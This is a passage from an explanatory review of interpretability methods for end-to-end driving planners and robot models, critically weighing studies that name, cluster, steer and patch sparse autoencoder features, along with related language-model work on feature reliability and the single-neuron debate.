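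Swann and colleagues tried to count such features in robot models. They call a feature general if it switches on briefly at the same kind of event in many recordings, such as when the gripper closes on an object, and memorised if it stays on for much of one recording or a few similar ones. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and trained simple classifiers to sort the rest. At one layer, the classifiers labelled 98% of features as memorised for a model trained on a small set of simulated tasks, and 95% for a model trained on more varied recordings of real robots. Averaged over four layers, the figures were 97% and 89%.

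Those exact percentages depend on a few hand-made labels, but the gap between the datasets suggests that more varied training data leads to more general features. The study also shows that a feature can be easy to describe without being general. People could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen features, even though most features were memorised. One feature, for instance, responds most strongly to a robot grasping chess pieces in a particular office. Neither driving team reports how many of its features are specific to a single drive.

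### Giving features names

To name a feature, Motzkus and Bernhard start with the scenes in which it is strongest and look for what they have in common. They also group features that tend to be active together, so one person can label a group at once. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and a third to driving on straight roads.

Relevance maps add a clue about location. The method starts from the score of a chosen path and works backwards through the planner, dividing the score among the activations at each layer in proportion to what they contributed:

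Rᵢ = ( zᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ ) × R_out

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its weight in the next step, and R_out is the amount to divide among the features. If two features contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to a score of 0.8, they receive shares of 0.6 and 0.2. The software then discards every share except that of the feature under study and traces that share back to the camera image. Unlike an ordinary heat map, the result shows which pixels affected the score through that one feature.

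In one scene, the maps distinguished two features that both respond to traffic ahead. GTRS receives images from two moments joined side by side, and each feature's map highlighted the leading car at a different moment. Judged by their strongest examples alone, the features might have looked like duplicates. But the maps can still be misleading, for example when one highlights everything except the object its feature depends on.

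The traffic-light scoring head gives its highest score when the scene has no traffic light, because it predicts that the car won't break a rule. Tracing a high score back to the image therefore may not lead to a traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest-scoring scenes instead, and suggest that future planners score violations directly.

They also removed inputs one at a time to see which features changed. Removing iPAD's rear camera changed no features, and they found no measurable effect on the output either. They suggest that the training data never made the camera necessary. This finding doesn't require naming any features, and it is useful for safety because an engineer who saw a rear camera in the design might assume that the planner used it to check for traffic approaching from behind.

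All these techniques depend on people finding a pattern in selected examples. The strongest examples don't show what a feature does at ordinary strengths. A feature named "red light" might respond most strongly to red lights but also, more weakly, to brake lights and red shop signs. Checking the name would require measuring the feature's precision and recall, as Kenny's team did for CW-Net's concepts. Neither autoencoder study reports these figures for its named features, and Motzkus and Bernhard say that clearly naming every feature is generally not feasible.

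Jin and colleagues make the first step less subjective by choosing events before looking at any features. Software finds the key points in a robot arm's movement, groups similar ones, and ranks features by how consistently they change at those points. For OpenVLA, the top five features in this ranking had almost no overlap with the five most active on average. In driving, researchers could find every moment when the car starts to brake and look for features that change just before. Features that are merely active throughout a drive would then rank low.

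### Four clusters, and what the 98.3% means

Gagvani and colleagues looked for groups of features that are active together. They first dropped features that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the 106,360 validation scenes, which left 258 of the 384. They linked two features if the correlation between their on-off patterns was at least 0.35 and treated each connected group of three or more as a cluster. This produced four clusters containing 161 features in total.

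The table describes the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most. Speed and braking are in standard deviations above or below the average scene.

| Cluster | Features | Route instruction | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped, going straight | 64 | Straight in all 50 | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Slow left turn | 36 | Left in all 50 | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| Fast, going straight | 34 | Straight in all 50 | +0.98 | −0.30 |
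| Slow right turn | 27 | Right in all 50 | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The grouping is fairly robust. A correlation threshold of 0.40 kept the same four clusters, with fewer features in each, and added two tiny ones. A different clustering method gave 94.3% of the features the same label. A threshold of 0.20 was too loose and merged almost everything into one cluster.

The team then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and predicted that the scene would have that cluster's usual route instruction. The predictions were right 98.3% of the time. This is the study's main result, and Gagvani and colleagues stress that the autoencoder was trained without labels.

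But the activations that the autoencoder decomposes are computed partly from the route instruction. Recovering the instruction shows that the autoencoder preserved it and that the instruction strongly influences which features are active together. It doesn't show that the planner inferred from the road where the car should go. The same applies to speed, which the planner can calculate from the past motion it receives.

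The overall accuracy of 98.3% also overstates how well the method works, because most scenes have the instruction to go straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, so between 78% and 89% of the scenes must be straight ones to give that average. Always guessing "straight" would therefore be 78% to 89% accurate. Weighting the three instructions equally lowers the method's accuracy to 93%.

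Each cluster's name combines only the most common route instruction with whether the speed was above or below average, so a cluster that mainly responded to waiting for pedestrians would still get a name such as "slow right turn".

### How much depends on the camera

If most features only reflected the route instruction and the car's past motion, they would reveal little about how the planner represents the road. To test this, Gagvani and colleagues ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with all three route instructions and two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres a second. They then calculated how much of the variation across the resulting 54,000 sets of feature strengths came from each input and from combinations of inputs.

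| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route instruction and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route instruction together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The combined entries cover effects that depend on more than one input. For example, if a red light raised a feature only when the car was moving, part of the effect would count towards the combined entry for the image and past motion. The entries that involve the image add up to about 33%. The other two thirds comes from the route instruction and past motion, without the image.

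This is good evidence that the features don't merely copy the other two inputs. Still, the image has less influence than one might expect, given that the planner needs it to see the road. The shares also depend on the design of the test, which paired every image equally often with "left", "right" and "straight", even where there was no left turn, and with a history that might not fit the image. In ordinary driving, where most instructions are to go straight, the route instruction would probably account for a smaller share.

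The image could be important even if it accounts for only a small share of the total variation. A feature that is active only when a pedestrian steps into the road would add almost nothing to that total, because such scenes are rare, but it could still determine whether the car stops.

### Which safety-relevant concepts turned up

The table sets out what each study offers for concepts that should affect a driver's choice of path.

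| Concept | GTRS, from Motzkus and Bernhard | Planner from Gagvani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Several features | No named feature |
| Junctions and lane markings | A cluster, plus a feature for left-turn markings | No separate cluster |
| The car's own speed | Features that correlate with it | Separate slow and fast clusters |
| Red light | No named feature | Some features change when an edit turns a green light red |
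| Stop sign or pedestrian | No named feature | Some features change when an edit adds one |
| Cyclist or roadworks | No named feature | No named feature |

The evidence is clearest for the vehicle ahead, where the examples that activate the features most strongly, the clusters and the relevance maps all support the same interpretation. The evidence for red lights is weaker. The edited images show that information about a light's colour reaches the second planner's features, but not that any one feature represents red lights in general, because the team reports which features changed with the edits rather than how well a feature distinguishes red lights from green ones across ordinary recordings.

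A planner may still use a concept that is missing from the table. The concept could be spread over several features, or a single feature could encode it without anyone having checked. Rare concepts are especially easy to miss in the Waymo study because, before clustering, a filter removed 125 of the 384 features for being active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes (about 530 scenes). Of those 125, 44 were never active, which leaves about 80 that were active on rare occasions. Some of these may be memorised drives. But a feature that is active only when a cyclist swerves or a child runs into the road would have similar statistics, so the filter would have removed it too.

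## Changing a feature to test whether it drives the car's decision

A feature may be strongly active at every red light and still have no effect on braking, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct all of a layer's activations, including any that the rest of the planner doesn't use. Both driving teams therefore tested what effect their features have. Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images and raised single features by hand. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how much features affect each of GTRS's scores, then removed three features.

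### Active without having an effect

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 5 at a red light and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second determines how hard the car brakes and is unrelated to traffic lights. A feature that follows only the first activation would detect red lights accurately, but changing it would not affect the braking, as with the probe direction whose slope is zero.

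A feature whose direction combines both activations is more misleading. It gets stronger at red lights because the first activation does, and raising it by hand makes the car brake because that also raises the second activation, even though this planner never brakes for a red light. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in language models, where it can mislead researchers even when they test a feature by replacing the activity along a single direction.

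Mismatches of this kind are common in language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a score used to choose features with the actual effect of steering those features. The score was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect, and in four sets of results it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested.

Gagvani and colleagues made a similar comparison for 270 features of their driving planner. They measured how each feature's strength was related to the planned movement in ordinary scenes, then raised the feature and measured how much the planned movement changed. The correlation in the table shows whether features more strongly related to the movement in ordinary scenes also had a larger effect on it when raised.

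| Planned movement | Features whose effect had the expected direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

For braking, knowing when a feature is active predicted the direction of its effect only slightly better than chance. The correlation is more encouraging and suggests that features with large effects were easier to predict. For curvature, a feature's usual association with curvature was a misleading guide to its effect.

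### Editing the camera image

Image edits test whether a visible change in the scene affects the features and the chosen path. Gagvani and colleagues automated the editing. An object detector listed what was in each image, a vision-language model proposed at most one edit that suited the scene, and an image generator made it. For example, the model would propose adding a pedestrian only where a crossing was visible. The team then ran the planner on the original and edited images, keeping its other inputs unchanged, and recorded how much each feature changed.

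They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. These included 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians, 95 red lights turned green and 46 added stop signs. One of the red-light edits produced the full stop described earlier, and an added stop sign shortened the planned path in another scene.

However, an edit may change more of the image than the team intended. In one failed edit, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on a pavement well away from the car's path. A third edit added a clear stop sign but shortened the planned path only slightly. The team averaged the feature changes over successful edits, but did not report how many edits succeeded or how often the planner stopped.

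Checking the images by hand reduces this problem. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited driving image to make sure the edit was complete, the road and other traffic were unchanged, and the picture looked real.

Even a perfect edit needs a comparison, because a planner may react to almost any change in its input. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six published driving models with two edits. One removed a pedestrian near the car's path. The other kept the pedestrian but gave the image a dark, bluish look, which shouldn't change where the car goes. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed.

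In every model, removing the pedestrian moved the planned path less than half as far as darkening the image did. The team also looked at 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian was going. Having the pedestrian in the image moved the path by at least half a metre on average and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

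These results are worrying, but the test was somewhat artificial. Darkening changes every pixel, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so the team set the models' speed input to 4 or 8 metres a second, which may not have matched the rest of the input. Still, an irrelevant edit is a useful control. Without one, Gagvani and colleagues can't rule out that some of their "red light" responses would occur with any image the generator had altered.

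### Raising one feature

An image edit changes many features at once, so it can't show which of them made the car stop. Steering tests one feature at a time. Gagvani and colleagues raised the strength zᵢ of feature i as follows and left the others alone:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ)

The scale sᵢ is usually the standard deviation of the feature's strength when it is active, and α takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. If a feature has a strength of 5 and a scale of 2, the planner runs with strengths of 5, 6, 7 and 9. The decoder turns each altered list of features back into activations, and the planner uses them to propose and score new paths. The team measured braking as the average planned deceleration over the five seconds, counting any moment of acceleration as zero.

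The test covered the 340 features that were active in at least one validation scene, using the scenes where each was strongest, up to 64 per feature. The best feature for braking, number 137, increased it by 0.72 standard deviations at the highest setting, and braking rose consistently with the feature's strength in every scene. For sideways movement, feature 326 had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations and was consistent in 95% of scenes. Curvature was harder to control, and its best feature was consistent in only 64% of scenes.

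Feature 137 belongs to the cluster for driving fast and straight, whose most typical scenes involve slightly less braking than average. Someone who named the feature based on its cluster would probably have expected it to keep the car moving. It may respond to something that matters when a fast car has to slow down, but the study doesn't establish what.

The steering results show that some features can control the planned path, but not that the planner needs them, because the team only raised the features. If a car still brakes at a red light after researchers set a feature to zero, that feature wasn't necessary for the stop, even if raising it can add braking. The team also raised each feature in the scenes where it was already strongest, so some of the strengths may exceed any that occur in normal driving. The paper reports no comparison with random changes of the same size.

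### Why 61% agreement is weak evidence

If a feature is part of why the car stops, the effects of editing the image and steering the feature should agree. Raising a feature that gets stronger when a light turns red should increase braking, and raising one that gets weaker should reduce it. Gagvani and colleagues checked this for the features that responded most to a red light, a new stop sign or a new pedestrian. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the sizes of the editing and steering effects was 0.172.

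The squared correlation is about 0.03, so how strongly a feature responds to the edit explains about 3% of the variation in how much braking it produces. With fewer than about 130 features in the comparison, a correlation this small would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 61% agreement may not reflect a real link, because the rate expected by chance can be higher than 50%. Suppose that 75% of the features got stronger after the edits and that 75% increased braking when raised, with no connection between the two. The signs would then agree in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. The 75% figures are invented for illustration.

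The design of the tests may explain some of the mismatch. The team measured braking in the scenes that activated each feature most strongly, rather than in the edited scenes, and a feature might matter only in combination with others. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate, though "weak" would be fairer, and they acknowledge that some features that respond to an edit don't clearly produce braking. The two tests show that images affect features and that features can affect paths, but not that the features that respond to a red light are the ones that stop the car.

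A more direct test would combine the two. Researchers could take a scene in which turning the light red made the car stop, keep the red light in the image, and set one feature back to its strength under the green light. If the planner then drove on, the stop depended on that feature. Neither study reports this test.

### Tracing features to scores

Setting a feature to a value from elsewhere and measuring the change in the output is called activation patching. Motzkus and Bernhard used it to build a circuit, a map of which features influence which of GTRS's scores. They replaced each feature with its average over the dataset, z̄ᵢ:

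Iₕᵢ = average of | fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ) |

Here fₕ is the output of scoring head h, such as the one for traffic lights, and z is the full list of feature strengths. If a head scores a path 0.9 before the replacement and 0.6 after it, the feature's influence in that scene is 0.3.

This takes a separate run for every feature in every scene. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score:

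αₕᵢ = (∂fₕ/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of every component of a language model on a pair of inputs. This estimate assumes that the slope is constant between a feature's current strength and its average, which is often false. Suppose a score rises by 0.3 for each unit of a feature but can't go above 1. At a strength of 5, the score is at its limit, so the slope and the estimated effect are both 0. But if the feature's average is 1, setting it to that value lowers the score from 1 to 0.3, a true effect of 0.7.

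Errors like this occur in practice. In a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one robot model. Most of the error may come from a few components, though. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2, an early language model, to four components.

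Motzkus and Bernhard used the quick estimate to choose candidate features, then measured the effects of those features exactly. For each head, they chose the features whose estimated influence exceeded a set fraction of the strongest feature's. Exact measurement corrects overestimated effects, but it can't recover a feature whose effect was wrongly estimated as near zero, because that feature never becomes a candidate. In GTRS, the features sit directly before the scoring heads, so testing one exactly requires rerunning only the heads. Measuring all 256 features in a sample of scenes would probably have been practical.

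### The car ahead and the traffic light

The circuit for a group of "car ahead" features showed that they influence every scoring head in GTRS. Much of this makes sense, because a vehicle in front limits how far the car can go and its position also indicates where the drivable lane is. When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for paths likely to hit the vehicle, the features influenced the two collision-related scores much more strongly, as they should.

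One of these features, number 58, influences the traffic-light score, which is the mix-up described earlier. Close vehicles and traffic lights often appear together in the recordings, so the network can reduce its training error by using the vehicle as a cue for the light. Researchers call this causal confusion, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes it as an open problem for end-to-end driving.

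A traffic light fills much less of the image than a vehicle ahead does, and training often does little to make up for the difference. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that most end-to-end models learn to detect vehicles and pedestrians but get no direct training on lights and signs. Yet 65% of the scenes in one NAVSIM test set contain at least one light or sign. When they trained a planner called VAD to locate lights and signs as an extra task, its average path error fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres.

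The benchmark also does little to expose the shortcut, because a planner could ignore traffic lights completely and lose only about one point on the traffic-light measure. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a baseline that continues at its current speed without using the cameras. This baseline scored 99.3% for obeying traffic lights in real scenes and 98.0% in synthetic ones, compared with 100% and 99.2% for the best entries.

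Human drivers also infer that a light is red when the traffic in front stops, especially if a lorry is hiding the light, so using the car ahead as a clue isn't necessarily a fault. Relying on that clue becomes dangerous if the planner does so when the light is visible and the road is clear. To test for this, researchers could remove the vehicle from an image, leave the light red, and see whether the traffic-light score for driving on rises. The edit is feasible, since *SparseWAM* includes 400 pairs of images with and without the vehicle ahead. Neither autoencoder study reports trying this test.

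### Scores for not breaking a rule

The traffic-light score is highest when there is no sign of a violation, which makes it hard to trace and can make patching misleading. For example, a red-light feature might have a strength of 0 on an empty country road and an average of 0.4 over the dataset. Setting it to its average adds a weak red-light signal to a scene that has no red light, which lowers the score. The circuit would then include the feature as influential, even though the road has no traffic light.

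At a real red light, the same feature might have a strength of 5. Patching lowers it to 0.4, so the score for driving on rises. The formula takes the absolute value of each effect, so it would add the two together even though they go in opposite directions. For the same reason, an exact influence from feature 58 doesn't show whether a car ahead makes GTRS more or less confident that a path obeys the light.

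Scoring violations directly, as Motzkus and Bernhard suggest, would let researchers trace a high score back to evidence of a violation. The planner could still subtract the score from 1 when it ranks the paths.

### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also used their circuits to try to improve the driving. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero in every scene and retested GTRS on NAVSIM.

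| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score rose by 0.096. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so the net gain over the original planner was 0.069. The car's progress fell by 0.10, which Motzkus and Bernhard describe as trading speed for safety.

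The scoring formula favours that trade. As Cao and colleagues set it out, the score for a scene is

score = C × A × D × L × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16

The first four terms are for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. P is progress, T is time to collision, K is lane keeping, and H and E are measures of comfort. A 0.10 drop in progress lowers the score by at most 0.10 × 5/16, or about 0.03. Leaving the drivable area sets A to 0, which makes the score for the whole scene 0. A planner that covers less distance in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so it can score higher even if its scene understanding is no better. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model called DiffusionDrive, which rarely came close to pedestrians because it planned only half the distance a human drove. Shortening all of GTRS's paths by about a sixth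 would show how much of the gain comes from shorter paths alone.

The choice of autoencoder also matters. With no features removed, the top-k versions compared earlier scored from 0.418 to 0.552, a spread larger than the gain from the removal. Still, the score after the removal, 0.593, is higher than any of these, so the removal probably had some effect. Removing many random sets of three features would show how unusual the gain is, but the study doesn't include this control.

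The paper also doesn't say whether the team chose the features on different scenes from those used to test the removal. If the scenes overlapped, part of the gain could come from choosing features that happened to hurt performance in that test. The risk is smaller than if the team had tried many removals and kept the best, because the circuits use GTRS's predicted scores rather than its benchmark results. But 256 features can form about 2.8 million sets of three, so a test on new scenes is needed.

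The starting point was also unusually poor, since GTRS with the autoencoder in place stayed on the drivable area in only about 75% of cases. In the original paper by Li and colleagues, single versions of GTRS did so in 95% to 98% of real scenes and 89% to 91% of synthetic ones. Motzkus and Bernhard refer only to the "NAVSIM evaluation dataset", so a harder selection of scenes could explain the difference. If it doesn't, the removal may have fixed a problem that GTRS doesn't have when running normally. Cao and colleagues discourage unofficial results on this benchmark because even small differences in set-up can change the scores.

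The experiment also shows little about concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what the three features respond to, so an engineer would know that removing them made the car more cautious but not what it had stopped taking into account. The result isn't evidence about the traffic-light shortcut either, because none of the three is feature 58 and the traffic-light score barely changed.

### Correcting the planner's scores

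Gagvani and colleagues tried a different repair, which leaves the features alone and uses them to correct the planner's scores. Their planner often proposes a good path but chooses a worse one. They trained a small add-on network to predict the error in each path's score from three inputs: the feature strengths, the path itself and the original score. The planner then adds the predicted error to the score:

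corrected score = original score + predicted error

This planner picks the path with the lowest score. If two paths score 1.2 and 1.4 metres and the add-on predicts errors of +0.5 and +0.1, the corrected scores are 1.7 and 1.5, so the planner switches to the second path. The planner and the autoencoder stay fixed during this training.

The add-on reduced the average path error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres on an error of 1.40 metres. The chosen path's average rank among the 50 candidates improved from 16.7 to 15.6, where 1 is closest to the human path. In one example, the planner chose to accelerate into a junction at a red light, and the correction made it stay still.

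Most of the gain doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The same add-on reduced the error by 2.74% when it received the planner's raw activations instead of the features, which is 80% of the improvement it achieved with the features. A version with a new encoder of the same size, trained from scratch for this task, reduced the error by 2.86%. Using the features instead of raw activations reduced the error by about 1 centimetre more. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so it is hard to know whether another run would show the same difference.

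Since the features contain no information beyond the activations, any advantage must come from presenting that information in a form that is easier to use. The planner's original scorer also receives these activations, so the add-on mainly shows that the scorer left useful information unused. That helps an engineer, but it isn't evidence that the features drove the original decisions. The add-on is another network without named concepts, and its output doesn't show which features led it to change a score.

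### No test on a moving car

Neither study changed a feature in a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but they tested in NAVSIM, which fixes each planned path for four seconds and gives the planner no new images during that time. Cao and colleagues found that NAVSIM scores explain about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores across 83 planners. They had to leave out the traffic-light score for that comparison, and they don't claim that the results predict how real vehicles drive. Kenny's team ran their traffic-cone test on a real car, but they changed the road and did not edit the concept scores.

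Feedback could change the outcome of both the steering and the removal. If researchers kept feature 137 raised, the car might brake to a standstill, or it might settle at a lower speed, because slowing down would change the images and past motion the planner uses to compute its features. The more cautious GTRS might avoid collisions, or it might hesitate halfway across a junction. Researchers have started to study this feedback in robot arms. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a controller that keeps adjusting the steering strength as the arm moves. In one task, the controller kept the arm high enough to place an object and still let it close a door properly.

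## How far concept labels and written reasons can be trusted

Steering or removing a feature can show what it does in one trained autoencoder, but not whether a second autoencoder would contain the same feature, or whether the feature responds every time its concept appears on the road. Most of the evidence on both points comes from language models, where researchers have used sparse autoencoders for longer. Planners are smaller and train on narrower data, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but the same weaknesses are worth checking for.

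### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

Training starts from random weights, and many different lists of features can reconstruct a layer about equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions that teams mapping the features of the same language model reported different results, but it gives no figures.

The length of the list also affects which features appear on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from a long list into a shorter one trained on the same language model. Some could replace a similar feature already on the shorter list, while others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the shorter list had missed something. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions and found that many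 were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Likewise, a planner's long list of features might have one feature for a lorry stopped at a red light, while a short list has separate features for lorries, stopped vehicles and red lights. Neither list would be wrong, but an engineer looking for the features that make the car brake would find different ones in each.

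GTRS shows some signs of this, since Motzkus and Bernhard's longer list spread the information about speed and route over more features. But that doesn't show whether a particular feature would reappear if the autoencoder were trained again. Feature 58, for example, responds to a car ahead and influences the traffic-light score. The team could retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start and look for a feature that is strong in the same scenes. Neither of the two driving studies includes such a repeat in its main results. Gagvani and colleagues got nearly the same clusters from two clustering methods, but both methods grouped the same features.

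Some claims depend more than others on which autoencoder was trained. Motzkus and Bernhard measured feature 58's influence by changing GTRS's activations, so their finding would stand even if no other autoencoder had such a feature. But a claim such as "this planner has no feature for cyclists" is based on one autoencoder's list of features, and another training run could overturn it.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

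Researchers have also trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The usual quality scores, averaged over all features, are often similar to those for a trained model. This may be because the text already contains the structure and random layers preserve much of it. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, so the finding is more a reason to doubt the scores than to doubt every feature.

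The same doubt applies to the 98.3% accuracy with which Gagvani and colleagues predicted the route instruction from their clusters. An untrained planner also receives the route instruction. Its random layers would mix the instruction with the other inputs, but the activations would probably still differ for left, right and straight. If clusters from an untrained planner predicted the instruction almost as well, the result would reflect the planner's input rather than what it learned about driving. The same question applies to GTRS's features for speed. Neither driving team reports this control in its main results, although it needs only a copy of the planner with fresh random weights.

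### When the concept is there and the feature is off

People usually name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly, so they don't see the scenes that should have activated it but didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these misses in language models. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had another language model write ten new passages of the same kind, and measured the fraction that also activated it. If a watermelon feature activates on eight of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.8.

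Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for lists of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for lists of about a million. Some features with a clear meaning still had low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for ease of interpretation, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor passages did not cause these failures. People compared 62 of the passages that had not activated the feature with real examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

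These averages probably make the features look better than they are. The team left out features that it found fewer than 15 times in two million word pieces, and features that often stopped responding when their passages were shortened. For the longest lists, these filters removed 79% of the features. Ten passages are also too few to catch occasional failures, since a feature that misses a quarter of cases would still score ten out of ten about once in 18 tries.

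Tian and colleagues describe absorption, one known reason a feature can stay off when its concept is present. A general feature such as "maths" stays off when a narrower one such as "algebra" is on, because the autoencoder can then use one feature instead of two. In a planner, a "pedestrian" feature might stay off for a child on a scooter because a rarer feature covers that case. An engineer who tested the "pedestrian" feature only on adults at crossings would miss this failure.

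For safety, a missed pedestrian matters more than a false alarm. Suppose a company argues that its car stops for pedestrians because a pedestrian feature raises the score for braking. If the feature is active when nobody is there, the car may brake needlessly and risk being hit from behind, but the log contains an active pedestrian feature and an empty road, so someone can investigate. If the feature stays off when a pedestrian is there, the company's argument provides no reason to expect the car to stop, and nothing in the log marks the scene for review.

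At a sensitivity of 0.87, the feature would miss 13 of every 100 pedestrians. The planner may still brake for them, because other features can carry the same information, but it would be braking for a reason the company hasn't examined. The car records many images of each pedestrian, but these probably don't give the feature independent chances to detect them, because successive images look almost the same.

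The closest figure for a driving system is the 77% recall of CW-Net, which learned from labels. Gagvani and colleagues nearly tested sensitivity by adding pedestrians to 145 images, but they averaged the responses. Even a feature that responded in all 145 images could miss about 2% of pedestrians.

### Easy to name, hard to steer with

An engineer who finds a clearly named feature will be tempted to steer with it, for instance by raising it to make the car more cautious. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with clearer features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six settings for how many features can be active at once.

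To measure clarity, a language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. To measure steering, the team raised a feature while the model wrote an answer, and a judge gave 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / ( 1/C + 1/I + 1/F )

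Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a feature gets no credit if it expresses its concept but ruins the text.

In about 65% of pairs of autoencoders, the one with clearer features was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance (a Kendall correlation of 0.30). The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, when only about 50 features were active at once, and disappeared at about 500 or more. When the team selected the features that most changed the model's next word, steering improved by about half compared with an earlier selection method, but it was no longer linked to clarity.

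This study ranks whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how often a clearly named feature fails to steer the model. The nearest evidence from driving concerns single features and is no more encouraging. In the planner from Gagvani and colleagues, the features that responded to edited images and those that produced braking agreed in direction only 61% of the time. Motzkus and Bernhard prefer clear features to slightly better driving. That suits a study of what GTRS represents, but an engineer trying to repair it might choose differently.

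### The dispute over single neurons

All of this assumes that researchers need an autoencoder. The usual reason for using one is superposition, the packing of several concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata blames the network's design and the tools of the time. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general,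 while a large network had several for particular kinds of car.

On this account, most neurons that still seem to mix several concepts expanded from a single one. For example, a language-model neuron that first detected "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

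In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a recent language model. A second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But it only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. Similar passages that don't activate it would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons respond to more than one meaning.

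Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Thezvi adds that the figures of 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 and about 90% for a newer model aren't directly comparable. Cammarata says the exact share depends on how many weak activations to count and what to treat as one thing. The estimate for the same old model still rose greatly, from 1.7% to about 70%, according to Hindustan Times. Together, these studies make a good case that arbitrary mixing is rarer than researchers believed.

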